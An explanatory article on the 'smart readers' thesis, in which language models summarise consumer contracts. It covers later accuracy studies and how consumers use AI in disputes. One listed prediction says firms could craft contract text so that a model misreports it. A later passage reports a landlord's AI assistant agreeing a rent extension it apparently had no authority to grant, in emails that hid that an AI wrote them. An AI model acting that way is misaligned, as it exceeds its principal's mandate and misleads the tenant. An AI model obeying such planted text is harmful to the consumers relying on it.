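# Arbel and Becher's "smart readers" thesis after ChatGPT: predictions, evidence and Becher's later views

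## What did Arbel and Becher predict in 2022?

A smart reader is a software tool, built on a language model, that reads a contract or privacy policy for a consumer and explains it, scores it or compares it with others. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel I. Becher named these tools in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, a 2022 article in the *George Washington Law Review*. They argued that smart readers could read the terms that consumers skip, and that firms might then have to compete on the fairness of those terms. They also expected wrong answers, manipulation by the firms that write the contracts, discrimination, and courts that would treat the problem of unread contracts as solved too soon. In May 2022 they made their case to a general audience in a short essay for The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*.

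Both texts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Arbel and Becher worked with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Their draft is dated 1 December 2020, and Solomon (2021) shared its abstract the following month in *With Online Terms of Service, What Happens When You Click 'Agree'?*, a message to a mailing list.

Arbel taught at the University of Alabama. Becher, who also publishes as Samuel Becher, taught at Victoria University of Wellington until 2026, when he moved to City University of Hong Kong. He had served on Israel's Standard Contracts Tribunal, and in 2021 he and Yehuda Adar published an article on administrative oversight of consumer contracts. Becher had therefore worked on regulatory responses to bad fine print before he and Arbel proposed a technological one.

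### Contracts that nobody reads

A standard-form contract is one that a firm writes in advance and offers to every customer on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Hardly anyone reads these contracts. Kolt (2022), in *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, cites a finding by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen that between 0.05 and 0.22 percent of retail software shoppers opened the licence agreement. Kolt explains that ordinary people lack the time, expertise and incentive to read such contracts.

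Lawyers call this the no-reading problem. It makes consent hard to take seriously, since customers don't know what they have agreed to, and it gives firms little reason to offer fair terms. There is also an underlying no-understanding problem, because people who do read a contract often misjudge what it means. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, ran standard readability tests on the sign-up agreements of 500 popular American websites. The average agreement was about as hard to read as an academic journal article.

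Courts nonetheless apply a duty to read. They hold people to terms they had an opportunity to read, whether or not they read them. Benoliel and Becher describe the duty as unilateral because the consumer must read the terms, but the firm has no general duty to make them readable.

Much of consumer law tries to make up for this. In their essay, Arbel and Becher list the remedies: bans on egregious terms, rules that key terms be conspicuous, labels and rankings, administrative oversight, and wide discretion for judges to strike terms down. They thought general agreement on any of these was far away. Some scholars had given up on getting consumers to read contracts. Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), dismissed attempts to make consumers read ever longer disclosures as quixotic. They wanted large sellers to check periodically what their customers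 believed the contract contained. A term at least as good as the median customer expected would be enforceable even if the seller had buried it. Arbel and Becher instead kept reading as the goal and proposed to make it nearly effortless.

### Four functions

The first thing a smart reader does is simplify. It turns legal prose into short, plain sentences.

A smart reader can also fit its explanation to the person who asks. In the essay's example, a curious teenager gets one version and a sophisticated adult gets another. The article goes further and has the tool adapt to language, culture and ways of thinking. Stacy-Ann Elvy, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, reviewed the article for Jotwell in November 2022. She describes the most useful form of the third function, explanation, in which a consumer asks what a clause could mean in practice and gets concrete examples.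 Explaining a text is closer to legal interpretation than simplifying it, and easier to get wrong, because the model has to work out what the text does rather than only shorten it.

The fourth function is benchmarking. The tool scores a contract or privacy policy, compares it with the industry average and points to competitors with better terms. This requires much more than a good paraphrase, because somebody has to gather the rival contracts and decide whether, say, a forced-arbitration clause is worse than a short warranty, and by how much. Yet Arbel and Becher's hopes for the market depend heavily on benchmarking, because a buyer who understands one bad contract can't switch to a better one without knowing of it.

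### A tablet licence, read by machine

The essay works through the example of a person about to buy a tablet, whose licence contains a clause headed "Controlling Law and Severability". The buyer clicks once and receives a two-sentence explanation, then asks what "severability" means and receives one more sentence. Arbel and Becher stress that a real language model produced the answers. The clause appears below, piece by piece, beside the model's explanation.

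| In the licence clause | In the machine's explanation |
|---|---|
| California law governs the licence | Present |
| California's conflict-of-law principles do not apply | Missing |
| The UN convention on international sales of goods does not apply | Missing |
| A consumer based in the UK gets the law of the jurisdiction where he or she lives | Present, but for anyone who lives in the UK, and as the law of "your country" |
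| If a court finds one part unenforceable, the rest stands | Missing from the first answer, present in the second |

This trade-off suits most buyers. Courts use conflict-of-law principles to decide which place's law applies, and the clause excludes those principles so that they can't lead a court to apply a law other than California's. Few tablet owners need to know that. The UN convention sets default rules for cross-border sales but generally excludes goods bought for personal use, so households lose little by not hearing about it, though a business ordering tablets from abroad has more reason to care.

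Other losses are more serious. The clause limits its British exception to consumers, but the explanation extends it to everyone who lives in the UK, so a London firm would get the wrong answer. The first explanation also left out severability. The buyer could ask about it only after seeing the word in the original clause, so someone who read only the summary would not have known to ask.

In many countries, mandatory consumer protection still applies despite a contract's choice of foreign law, but neither the clause nor the explanation includes this. A buyer in France who learns only that California law applies has an accurate account of the text but may misunderstand his or her rights.

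The example shows four sentences of boilerplate being simplified and explained. Arbel and Becher picked it as an illustration, and it gives no error rate.

### How a few readers could protect everyone

Arbel and Becher thought such a tool could matter even if most people never used it. Their reasoning drew on an older idea in the economics of contracts, the informed minority. As Bakos and colleagues summarise it, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde's model shows that sellers will not necessarily offer one-sided terms even when most buyers never read them. A group of buyers who care enough about the terms can push the seller to offer everyone fairer ones.

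In a constructed example, a seller has 100 buyers and earns $20 on each if the contract contains a harsh term, or $19 if it does not. If nobody reads the contract, the seller earns $2,000 with the harsh term and $1,900 without it, so the seller keeps the term. If five buyers would read the contract and leave over the term, the seller earns $1,900 either way. If six would leave, the harsh contract earns only 94 × $20 = $1,880, so the seller drops the term, and the 94 buyers who read nothing get the better contract too.

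In general, if *h* is the profit per buyer with the harsh term and *f* the profit without it, dropping the term is more profitable once the share of buyers who would leave exceeds (*h* − *f*)/*h*. Here that is 5 percent. If the term were worth $5 per buyer instead of $1, the threshold would be 25 percent, so more buyers must be willing to leave before a seller gains by dropping a more lucrative term. Even 5 percent is more than twenty times the highest share of software shoppers who opened the licence. Smart readers could narrow that gap by informing more buyers without requiring them to read the fine print themselves.

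The mechanism fails if the seller can tell who the readers are. If the seller offers the fair contract only to the six readers, it earns 6 × $19 + 94 × $20 = $1,994, more than under either alternative. Having more readers would not help the others. With 50 readers, separate contracts earn $1,950, still more than the $1,900 from offering everyone the fair contract. As long as identifying readers costs nothing, the seller gains by keeping the harsh term for everyone else. Schwartz and Wilde's result therefore requires that sellers cannot discriminate between the two groups. It also assumes that buyers share the same taste for quality. If readers care about privacy and everyone else cares only about price, pressure from the readers may produce a contract the majority would not have chosen.

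Kolt also raises a doubt about the readers, who must still do the mental work of deciding what to do about a contract once they understand it. In the example, a buyer who learns of the harsh term and buys anyway puts no pressure on the seller.

### What the law would have to rethink

If people stop being ignorant of their contracts, rules that exist because of that ignorance need another justification. According to Elvy, Arbel and Becher suggested that consumers' failure to read contracts may be more a technological problem than an ethical one that calls for legal intervention. She also reports their suggestion that smart readers may soon make obsolete the argument that consumers need protection because they don't read. They did not extend this to every argument for protection. Other market failures would remain, such as monopoly, where consumers have to sign the contract even if they understand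 it.

This is in tension with their warning that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early. The two positions are consistent only if protection may lose part of its rationale once people use reliable tools, not as soon as the tools exist. A court that treated the availability of tools as if it were use would repeat the logic of the duty to read, replacing the opportunity to read with the opportunity to use an app.

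### The predictions and warnings

Arbel and Becher were more confident in some of their claims than in others. Some of the detail below comes from a machine-generated summary of the article on Arbel's website (Arbel 2022), which shows what they emphasized less precisely than their own abstract and essay do.

1. Language models can simplify, personalise, explain and benchmark consumer contracts. This was their firmest claim. They wrote that machines could already do the reading, and offered real outputs as proof of concept. A systematic test of accuracy came later, in their own *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2025).

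2. Consumers will use the tools. Here they were openly unsure, and the essay concedes that people may ignore smart readers even if they are free. The summary on Arbel's site names aversion to reading and cognitive biases as obstacles, with quality, cost and ease of use as the deciding factors. It also treats the outcome as evidence in an old dispute. If people skip contracts because reading is expensive, cheap reading should change their behaviour; if they skip them because they see no point, it should not.

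3. Firms will compete over terms. The authors thought this could happen in certain markets, even without wide adoption. The claim is conditional, and the evidence for it would be contracts that improve where the tools spread.

4. Smart readers will make mistakes. They called this inevitable. How much it matters they left open, since the fair comparison is with human error. A correlated error, in which the model misreads the same clause for every user, is worse than an isolated one because it can blind the whole informed minority at once. They also worried about oversimplification, and about how little recourse a misled consumer would have.

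5. Firms can mount adversarial attacks, writing contract text so that a model misreports what it says or implies. The authors were firm that this is possible and that the legal system is badly placed to detect or deter it. They gave no forecast of how often firms would try. The firm does have an unusual advantage here, because it writes the very text that the model reads.

6. Firms may discriminate, with better terms for customers they suspect of using smart readers and worse ones for the rest. The authors presented this as a risk. The summary adds that firms could use data from the tools for redlining, the practice of denying whole groups of people a service or offering it to them on worse terms, and that the models may carry biases of their own.

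7. Consumers may obey terms that no court would enforce. This was a narrower, conditional warning, and it depends on tools that report what a contract says without flagging what the law forbids. A tenant who reads a faithful summary of an invalid clause might give up a good claim that he or she would have pursued in ignorance.

8. Courts and legislators may relax consumer protection too early. The authors said only that this might happen, but they were definite about the response: lawmakers should resist expanding the duty to read before the tools have earned it, and existing safeguards should not simply fall away.

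## Can language models explain consumer contracts accurately enough?

In *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher had several language models rewrite real consumer contracts in plain language and compared the results with the originals. The rewrites were much shorter and usually easier to read, but some misstated the customer's rights. Researchers who have since given readers newer models found that a tool can make a contract feel far easier to read without helping people understand more of it.

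### Shorter contracts, but not always simpler ones

*How Smart Are Smart Readers?* appeared online in February 2025, but the models in it are older. Arbel and Becher used Claude-001, an early Anthropic model, and OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 and ChatGPT-Turbo. For individual clauses, they used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The detailed results here come from a machine-generated summary of the chapter, posted on Arbel's website.

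The contracts came from large companies such as Netflix, Google and Spotify. After several revisions, the authors settled on a prompt that asked for shorter, simpler text that lost no information and kept the necessary legal concepts. These demands are in tension because legal qualifications usually add words. The models could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the authors also built their own smart reader to work through long contracts in chunks.

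Two versions of the abstract of *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* give different figures for how much the models shortened contracts. The early version, in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, gives a reduction of 49 percent. The later version gives 66.9 percent and a reading time saving of 14 minutes and 41 seconds. The detailed results fit the later figures. On average, the models reduced contracts to about 30 percent of their original length, and the estimated reading time fell from 20 minutes and 45 seconds to 6 minutes and 6 seconds. Individual models varied widely, even with similar prompts.

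According to the later abstract, smart readers also turn college-level texts into texts that a fifth-grader can read. That was true of the best model only. The authors used the Flesch-Kincaid test, which estimates how many years of American schooling a text demands:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The original contracts typically read at a grade level between 10 and 14. Claude-001 lowered the level by 5.6 grades to 5.4, which implies a starting average of 11. The average reduction across all the models was only 1.47 grades, so the average rewrite still read at about grade 9.5. Some models made the contracts harder to read, despite a prompt to simplify them.

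Difficult words fell by 61 percent on average, but the texts also lost about two-thirds of all their words. If the 61 percent is a raw count, difficult words were at least as common in the shortened texts as in the originals, so the drop would not show that the wording became simpler.

The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so a rewrite that drops a customer's right can score better than one that keeps it. Arbel and Becher acknowledged that such tests have limited validity and are easy to manipulate, and they also judged the content themselves. They listed 11 "traps" for unwary customers in Spotify's terms and looked for each in the versions by ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude. Both models conveyed most of the traps, but their omissions differed, so a consumer might do better with two models than with one. This was a subjective check of one contract, so it can't provide a general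 error rate.

### Two small omissions

The authors then gave GPT-4 single clauses that matter to consumers, including the arbitration agreement in the Wall Street Journal's subscriber terms. On average, its rewrites halved the years of schooling a reader would need.

The original clause sends most disputes to private arbitration, with exceptions for intellectual property and small claims. Subscribers give up a jury trial and can't join a class action, but they keep the right to complain to state and federal agencies. GPT-4 lowered the clause's reading level from PhD to eighth grade. It also made arbitration less prominent, changed the meaning of "intellectual property" and "equitable relief" (a court order to do or stop something, rather than pay money), and omitted the right to complain to agencies.

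A subscriber who reads only the rewrite learns that they mostly can't sue in court or join a class action, but not that they can still complain to a regulator. For someone who has lost a small sum, that may be the most useful option. Complaining usually costs little, and an agency that receives many complaints can act against the firm on behalf of everyone. The subscriber's arbitration agreement does not bind the agency.

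GPT-4 shortened Netflix's cancellation clause even less, by only 16 percent, so heavy compression does not explain the error it made there. The original makes payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". GPT-4 left out that qualification and wrote that Netflix cannot refund payments. The omission makes no difference to customers whose local law gives them no right to a refund, but it makes the rewrite false for those whose law requires one. The missing phrase would not have told these customers what the law provides, but it would have shown them that they needed to check.

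Contracts often state a broad rule and then limit it with a short phrase. The phrase looks like filler to a general reader, and it matters only to the few customers who have a claim. A summary that omits it can therefore preserve nearly everything in the clause and still mislead the customers who most need the summary.

Other rewrites had similar faults. The rewrite of Airbnb's privacy policy was half as long as the original and omitted that the company may collect users' friend lists. The Amazon rewrite made clear that goods become the customer's once the carrier has them, but not that the customer bears the loss if the delivery fails. In Spotify's terms, GPT-4 replaced the legal term "consequential" damages with "follow-on" damages.

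Arbel and Becher still concluded that smart readers had arrived. They thought the tools could not replace lawyers but were a marked improvement for contracts people would otherwise never read. Comparing the tools with not reading at all is fair for someone choosing a subscription, but less fair for someone deciding whether to ask for money back, because a wrong summary can discourage them from pursuing a good claim.

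### Newer models

Checks of newer models are encouraging but narrow. Huang, August and Sundaram (2026), in *TermSight*, built a reading tool on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and inspected samples of its output before giving it to readers. Of 113 scenarios the model wrote to illustrate contract terms, one was factually wrong. The contract said that users gain no ownership of content they download, but the scenario warned that they might lose ownership of content they upload. All 113 definitions were correct, though four were too general.

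The model also labelled passages by whom they favoured and how relevant they were to the user. Five of 116 passages (about 4 percent) had a flawed label because the model lacked the surrounding context. The tool divided one social media site's terms into 759 passages, so at the same rate about 33 of them would have a flawed label.

OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, interpreted one insurance clause more accurately than two experts. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), in *Read But Not Understood?*, wrote a set of insurance scenarios for an experiment and used several AI models to check the answers. In one scenario, hidden termite damage makes a deck collapse. Two of the authors, both law professors who specialise in insurance, had decided that the policy clearly covered the loss. o3 identified a later condition under which the policy pays for a deck only if the damage results directly from the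 collapse of a building or part of one. The professors had stopped weighing the text once they reached an answer, and they changed their answer key. The models' answers matched the professors' on every other scenario, but this doesn't independently measure the models' accuracy, because they helped to settle the key.

Before a model can explain a relevant passage, it has to find it. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on privacy policies that people had already annotated. When the model assigned a passage to a category, such as data security, it was right 90 percent of the time. But it found only 53 percent of the relevant passages overall, and 16 percent of those about how long a company keeps data. It did much better on passages about opting out, finding at least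 94 percent. A consumer who sees only the model's output cannot tell that it missed passages.

Detecting unfair clauses is harder still, because the tool must compare a clause with an outside standard. Huang and colleagues describe an older system, CLAUDETTE, that searches terms of service for a predefined set of potentially unfair clauses. Their own tool classifies passages more loosely, by whether they give control to the company or to the user. It would flag a website's broad licence to reuse its customers' photos, but a term can favour the company and still be enforceable. Neither their check nor the other tests described here measured whether a model can recognise a clause that a court would strike down. Arbel and Becher's warning about consumers who obey invalid terms depends on that ability.

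A common remedy for invented answers could make this harder. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, found eight kinds of fault in their browser extension, PRISMe, including invented facts, generic answers and euphemistic language. They then made the tool retrieve passages from the policy before answering, and reran the questions that 22 participants had asked. The invented facts disappeared, but the tool now declined some questions that went beyond the policy. The Netflix customer's question about refunds also goes beyond the contract, because the answer depends on local law.

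### Easier to read, but no better understood

An accurate explanation helps only if the reader reads and understands it. Huang and colleagues' tool, TermSight, shows the original contract beside one-sentence summaries of at most 12 words. Colours mark which side a passage favours and whether it is relevant to the user. Readers can click on a summary to see the original wording, and can open definitions and scenarios for unfamiliar phrases.

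Twenty people each read two sets of terms, one from Reddit and one from the online marketplace Poshmark. They used TermSight for one set and a plain reader with a table of contents for the other. Each set contained 14 or 15 policies, and participants had ten minutes per set.

The 20 participants rated TermSight higher than the plain reader on all seven measures of the reading experience, including ease, perceived understanding and willingness to read, and 19 preferred it. Their comprehension and recall scores did not differ significantly between the two. On average, they answered 2.00 of six comprehension questions correctly with TermSight and 2.15 with the plain reader, and recalled 1.54 correct facts with TermSight and 1.30 without it.

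Huang and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have been too short or distracted readers from the original text. They also point to the volume of the terms. Of the 759 passages in the social media terms, TermSight marked 172 as relevant to the reader's assigned profile, and only six of those contained answers to the test questions. Reading all 172 in ten minutes would leave about three and a half seconds for each. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its questions required the original text, so it may not have measured some of what people learned from the summaries.

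In a different setting, Sun and colleagues found that a conversational agent clearly helped people understand privacy policies. They split 100 people into one group that read the policies directly and another that used an agent, which picked out important points and then answered questions. The agent's users scored 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension, compared with 1.8 for the other group. They also finished in 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8 and rated the task much easier.

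Differences between the studies could explain the contrast. TermSight's users had to navigate more than a dozen documents themselves, while the agent directed its users to a few key points. A three-point test is also much less demanding, and an agent that raises data sharing and opt-outs will appear effective if the questions cover those subjects. The results suggest that current tools are better at conveying a few selected points than at giving people a working knowledge of a whole contract.

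### When reading the contract makes things worse

Neither study fully separates the no-reading problem from the no-understanding problem, because people who score badly may have skipped the relevant text. Schwarcz and colleagues designed their experiment to separate them. They recruited about 2,500 American homeowners and analysed 2,440 responses. All participants judged whether a typical homeowners policy would cover certain losses. One group answered from general knowledge, while the other also saw the relevant excerpt from the most common American policy template, so it did not have to search for the text.

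| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages a house | No | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62.0% | 37.1% |
| Customer of a home business falls | No | 47.9% | 63.6% |
| Friend falls at a small gathering | Yes | 52.3% | 65.7% |
| Deck collapses from hidden termites | No | 39.0% | 20.2% |
| Deck collapses from known termites | No | 58.8% | 59.8% |
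| Faulty switch starts a fire | Yes | 53.0% | 20.7% |

The text helped in three scenarios, made no real difference in one and did harm in three. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the harm ranged from about 18 to 33 percentage points. Earlier research had suggested that consumers generally interpret clear contract terms correctly.

The two earthquake scenarios show what probably happened, since both used the same policy excerpt. The excerpt covers direct physical loss to the property, then excludes losses from earth movement, including earthquakes, and finally restores cover for a fire that results from the earth movement. A reader who stops at the exclusion gets the first scenario right and the second wrong. The same thing may have happened with the faulty switch, which the owner had seen sparking before the fire. The policy excludes "neglect", but later defines it as a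 failure to protect property during or after a loss.

Schwarcz and colleagues call this partial reading or partial understanding. They can't tell from their data whether people stopped reading or read on without understanding the rest. The problem may be worse in insurance than elsewhere, because policies often go back and forth like this between cover, exclusions and exceptions.

People who saw the text were more confident in six of the seven scenarios, even where it misled them. In the scenario about a deck with hidden termites, the share who felt very or extremely confident rose from 31.6 to 56.9 percent, while the share who answered correctly fell by almost half. Income, race and experience with insurance made little difference to how well people used the text.

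This weakens the case for the duty to read. Someone who skips a contract arguably takes a risk, but that justifies enforcing the contract against them only if reading it would have helped. A reliable smart reader might make reading helpful, and so restore the argument for holding consumers to their contracts.

Schwarcz and colleagues name smart readers as one possible remedy. They suggest that lawmakers require firms to publish their consumer contracts, encourage regulated firms to offer AI tools, and help platforms such as Amazon build them in. They did not test the idea, but adding a third group that saw a model's answer instead of the policy text would test it directly.

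Their results support Arbel and Becher's thesis in one respect. Getting consumers to look at contracts is not enough, and they also need something that works out what the text means. A model that reads a clause through to its last exception would address the mistake these homeowners made, and o3 did this where two experts had not.

But a careless summary would repeat the mistake. "Earthquake damage is not covered" is a fair summary of the exclusion, but it gives the wrong answer to a homeowner whose house burned down. GPT-4 made the same kind of error with Netflix's refunds. Readers might also trust such a summary too much. TermSight's users felt they understood more, although their scores had not risen.

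The risk is smaller when a consumer asks about a particular loss, because the tool has to apply the whole clause to the facts. People also have more reason to read carefully once a dispute has begun. But Arbel and Becher's hope that firms will compete over terms depends on what buyers understand before they sign, when they don't know which exception will matter to them.

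## Do consumers use AI on their contracts, and has it made them stronger?

On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jotwell published Stacy-Ann Elvy's review of *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*. Elvy found the case for smart readers convincing, including the claim that they could make people more aware of better offers elsewhere. Some enthusiasm was to be expected, since Jotwell exists for scholars to recommend work they like. Elvy also kept the benefits conditional. Consumers could "in theory" scan a contract with a phone, and their understanding might improve if they adopted the tools widely. She later co-edited the book in which Arbel and Becher published *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*

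Four years later, anyone with a phone can do what Elvy described. There is very little evidence of how many people do so before signing a contract, but there is more evidence of people using AI afterwards, when something has gone wrong.

### Plenty of tools, few figures

Consumers can now paste a contract into a general chatbot or use the contract features in document software such as Adobe's, so they no longer need a special app. The mass media now recommend this too. In *Let AI read the fine print* (2026), the American radio host Kim Komando gave listeners a prompt for checking a lease and advice on finding hidden fees and renewal traps.

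None of this shows how many people follow the advice. Adobe ran a survey in 2025, but it sells the contract features, so its figures need independent support. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, in which 68 percent said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. The figure covers all personal tasks, so it includes people who use an agent to plan meals as well as those who use one to check a loan agreement. Half the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had asked it to make. They may be happier to let it read a contract, which doesn't directly put money at risk.

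In some anecdotes, consumers use AI before signing a contract. Blaze Media describes young car buyers who bring AI to the dealership, and quotes a parent who wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had saved their daughter more than $3,000. This is close to what Arbel and Becher had in mind, but car buyers negotiate prices individually, so the daughter's saving doesn't help the next customer.

There appears to be no independent figure for how many people check terms with AI before accepting them. Bakos and colleagues could count the shoppers who opened a licence agreement, but AI use would be harder to measure because a landlord's website wouldn't record a tenant sending a photo of the lease to a chatbot. There also seems to be no documented case of a firm improving its standard terms because its customers had started using AI.

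### Hoffman's case that disputes matter more

David Hoffman, who teaches contract law at the University of Pennsylvania, credits Arbel and Becher with seeing how AI could help consumers before most of their colleagues had tried GPT-3. They had asked how it would change what people read before they agree, but Hoffman thinks its main effect, for now, is on disputes after signing. He makes this argument in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, an undated post in his newsletter that he apparently wrote between March and July 2026.

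His argument has several steps, and some have much more behind them than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Complaint letters become cheap | Examples: a tenant's ChatGPT letter, and templates on sale for $3 to $15 |
| A good letter no longer shows that the sender will fight | Reasoning, without direct evidence |
| Firms answer with their own AI | Examples of firms using AI; a forecast that consumers' AI will force others to follow |
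| Contracts state the grounds for refusing a claim more vaguely | Forecast |
| Contracts impose stricter procedures | Forecast, supported by a lawyer's prediction about court cases |

His lead example is a New York tenant called Svetlana, whose story Fox News had reported about three years earlier, in spring 2023, in *ChatGPT can pass bar exam in 90th percentile*. Her building's washers and dryers had been out of order for more than two years. Days after she filed for a rent reduction, her landlord raised the rent from $1,389 to $1,395. She had ChatGPT draft a letter that cited New York's rent stabilization code and called the increase retaliation, and the laundry rooms reopened.

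Hoffman credits the letter with getting the machines fixed, and it may have done so. But Svetlana told Good News Network that the landlord never officially replied and that she learned of the repair from a sign in the building. Her earlier request for a rent reduction also gave the landlord a reason to fix the machines.

### What happens when a letter costs nothing

A lawyer's letter used to work partly because it was expensive. A consumer who had paid for one would probably pursue the dispute further, so the firm had reason to settle. Once anyone can produce a similar letter for free, the firm can infer much less from it about whether the consumer will persist.

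In a hypothetical example, a landlord wrongly keeps a $1,000 deposit from each of 100 tenants. Ten of them would sue, and each lawsuit would cost the landlord $1,500, including the deposit. When a lawyer's letter costs $300, only those ten send one, and the landlord pays them $10,000 in total because ignoring them would cost $15,000. When letters become free, all 100 tenants send one, and the landlord can't tell which ten would sue. Paying everyone would cost $100,000, while ignoring everyone would still cost $15,000. The landlord therefore ignores the letters, and the ten have to sue for deposits they could previously recover with a letter.

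In this example, the letters regain their force only if at least 67 of the 100 tenants would go to court. AI could help with that too, by making a small claim easier to prepare. Hoffman expects firms to look for things that people can't easily fake, such as a complaint to a regulator, a lawyer on retainer, proper documents or an appearance in small claims court. How much consumers gain from AI would then depend on whether they can actually use the courts and regulators behind the threat. Hoffman doubts that the total number of lawsuits will change much.

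Firms also use AI. Hoffman cites Allstate, an American insurer whose claims staff send about 50,000 messages a day. Allstate's chief information officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI now writes nearly all of them and that staff check them for accuracy. Allstate might have automated its messages anyway to save money, so the example doesn't show that customers' use of AI forced the change. It also doesn't show that the software decides who gets paid. In health insurance, the two sides are closer to a direct contest. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, describes patients and doctors using AI to fight denied claims and large bills while American states try to restrict insurers' use of it.

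Another difficulty is that AI can tell consumers what they were promised but can't enforce the promise. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, reports that a landlord's AI assistant emailed Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina, and agreed that she could pay $4,000 in overdue rent on 30 November. The emails did not disclose that an AI had written them. Days later she received an eviction notice, and the leasing office told her that the assistant had granted the extension by mistake. Mack has gone to court to try to reverse the eviction.

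### Vaguer terms and stricter procedures

Hoffman's boldest forecast is that AI could change how firms write contracts, in one of two opposite directions. Firms might write more detailed contracts, because consumers can now easily attack any ambiguity and firms can use AI to find weak spots before their customers do. Or they might write vaguer ones, because a language model given a precise exclusion and a sympathetic set of facts can quickly produce several reasons why the exclusion does not apply. A phrase such as "reasonable wear and tear" is harder to attack from the text alone, because the argument depends on facts that the consumer may not have.

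He expects firms to mix vague and strict terms. They would word the grounds for refusing a claim loosely to keep their discretion, but add strict deadlines, document requirements and other procedural hurdles. For example, a tenant might face a vague standard for what counts as damage and an absolute rule that any objection must arrive within seven days, with photographs.

*Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for the first possibility. It starts from the cost of writing finer distinctions. If a contract already grades performance on ten levels, an eleventh must be told apart from its neighbours, and the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of levels. The extra level matters in few cases, so it is seldom worth writing. Costs that arise after signing change that calculation and push the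 parties towards a more complete contract. Hoffman would reply that a firm facing thousands of AI-assisted customers may prefer discretion to completeness.

Neither side has shown that consumer contracts are changing as it predicts. Hoffman says firms already anticipate the shift to procedure, but his evidence is a comment by Alan Heimlich, an insurance lawyer, in Insurify's *Clean Look, Costly Flaws*. Heimlich predicted that courts would dismiss more claims on procedural grounds because AI-written filings neglect court rules. Those dismissals would happen under existing rules, so his comment isn't evidence that insurers are rewriting their policies.

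A commenter on Hoffman's post raised a further problem with longer contracts, which is that each new term gives an AI tool another place to look for an ambiguity or a conflict with another term. The same would apply to the extra procedures Hoffman expects. He notes that courts sometimes use a doctrine called estoppel to stop a firm from relying on a missed deadline, though he thinks this mostly helps people who can afford a lawyer.

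### The health insurance preview

Hoffman looks to American health insurance to see where consumer contracts may be heading, drawing on an interview with Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University. Rogin, Mufson and Immell introduce the interview, in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, by reporting that 73 million Americans on Affordable Care Act plans had claims denied in 2023 and that fewer than 1 percent appealed. The 73 million must be claims rather than people, since the government-run exchanges that sell these plans cover only about 21 million people a year. Because appeals are so rare, a tool that makes them easy could help many patients.

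Sources disagree about how often appeals succeed. Hoffman writes that most did, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that insurers uphold more than half of the denials that patients appeal. Claimable, which sells AI-written appeal letters for $50, reports a 75 percent success rate, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. Without a comparison group, that rate does not show how much the letters help. People who pay for an appeal may have better cases than those who don't, and the company chooses which illnesses and drugs it covers.

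Oliva expects insurers to have the advantage eventually, because AI can use their long claims histories to identify patients who are unlikely to appeal or to live until an appeal is over. Some doctors have begun to retaliate by having ChatGPT write very long appeals that take insurers time to process.

Hoffman concludes that outcomes will depend less on the contract itself and more on what the firm knows about a customer's willingness to fight, whether the customer followed the procedures, and whether regulators and small claims courts can handle the complaints. He thinks help with procedure is probably AI's largest practical benefit to consumers, and expects people to abandon fewer valid claims. But he also expects firms to raise prices to cover the cost of these disputes, and to pay some AI-assisted customers while stonewalling others. Like Arbel and Becher, he worries that the law will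 start to assume everyone has AI help and penalise those who don't use it. He would put public money into insurance regulators, simplify small claims, standardise complaint forms and make large landlords disclose data on the deductions they take.

### A refund for one customer, the same terms for the rest

Even if AI helps consumers win many disputes, standard terms may not change. An informed minority of buyers can improve terms for everyone only if sellers can't tell those buyers from the rest, but a customer who disputes a charge identifies herself. The firm can refund her and keep charging the others.

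Suppose a firm charges 1,000 customers a questionable fee of $50, refunds anyone who complains, and spends $20 handling each complaint. If 100 customers complain, the fee brings in 900 × $50 − 100 × $20 = $43,000. The firm profits from the fee as long as the share of customers who complain stays below *F*/(*F* + *c*), where *F* is the fee and *c* is the cost of handling a complaint. Here that threshold is about 71 percent. If the firm's own AI cuts the handling cost to $5, the threshold rises to about 91 percent.

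Buyers who refuse to sign have more influence than buyers who sign and later dispute the contract, because the seller loses the whole profit on the sale. A rise in successful disputes would therefore be weak evidence for Arbel and Becher's thesis.

A regulator can use one customer's complaint to improve a contract for all of a firm's customers. *The not-so-fine print* (Montgomery, 2026) explains how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does this. The FCA reviews terms it learns about through supervision, social media and referrals from consumers and others. If it finds a term unfair, it expects the firm to change or delete the term, stop relying on it in existing contracts and compensate customers who were harmed. One crypto firm dropped storage fees that could exceed £40,000 a year. A travel insurer clarified what counted as a 12-hour delay and paid £18,000 to customers whose claims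 it had wrongly refused.

Customers who had never read those contracts benefited too. AI could add to this kind of pressure by helping people write complaints that regulators can use. It could also lead to more complaints than regulators can handle, so Hoffman wants standard forms that would let regulators spot the worst firms.

### The more hopeful economic case

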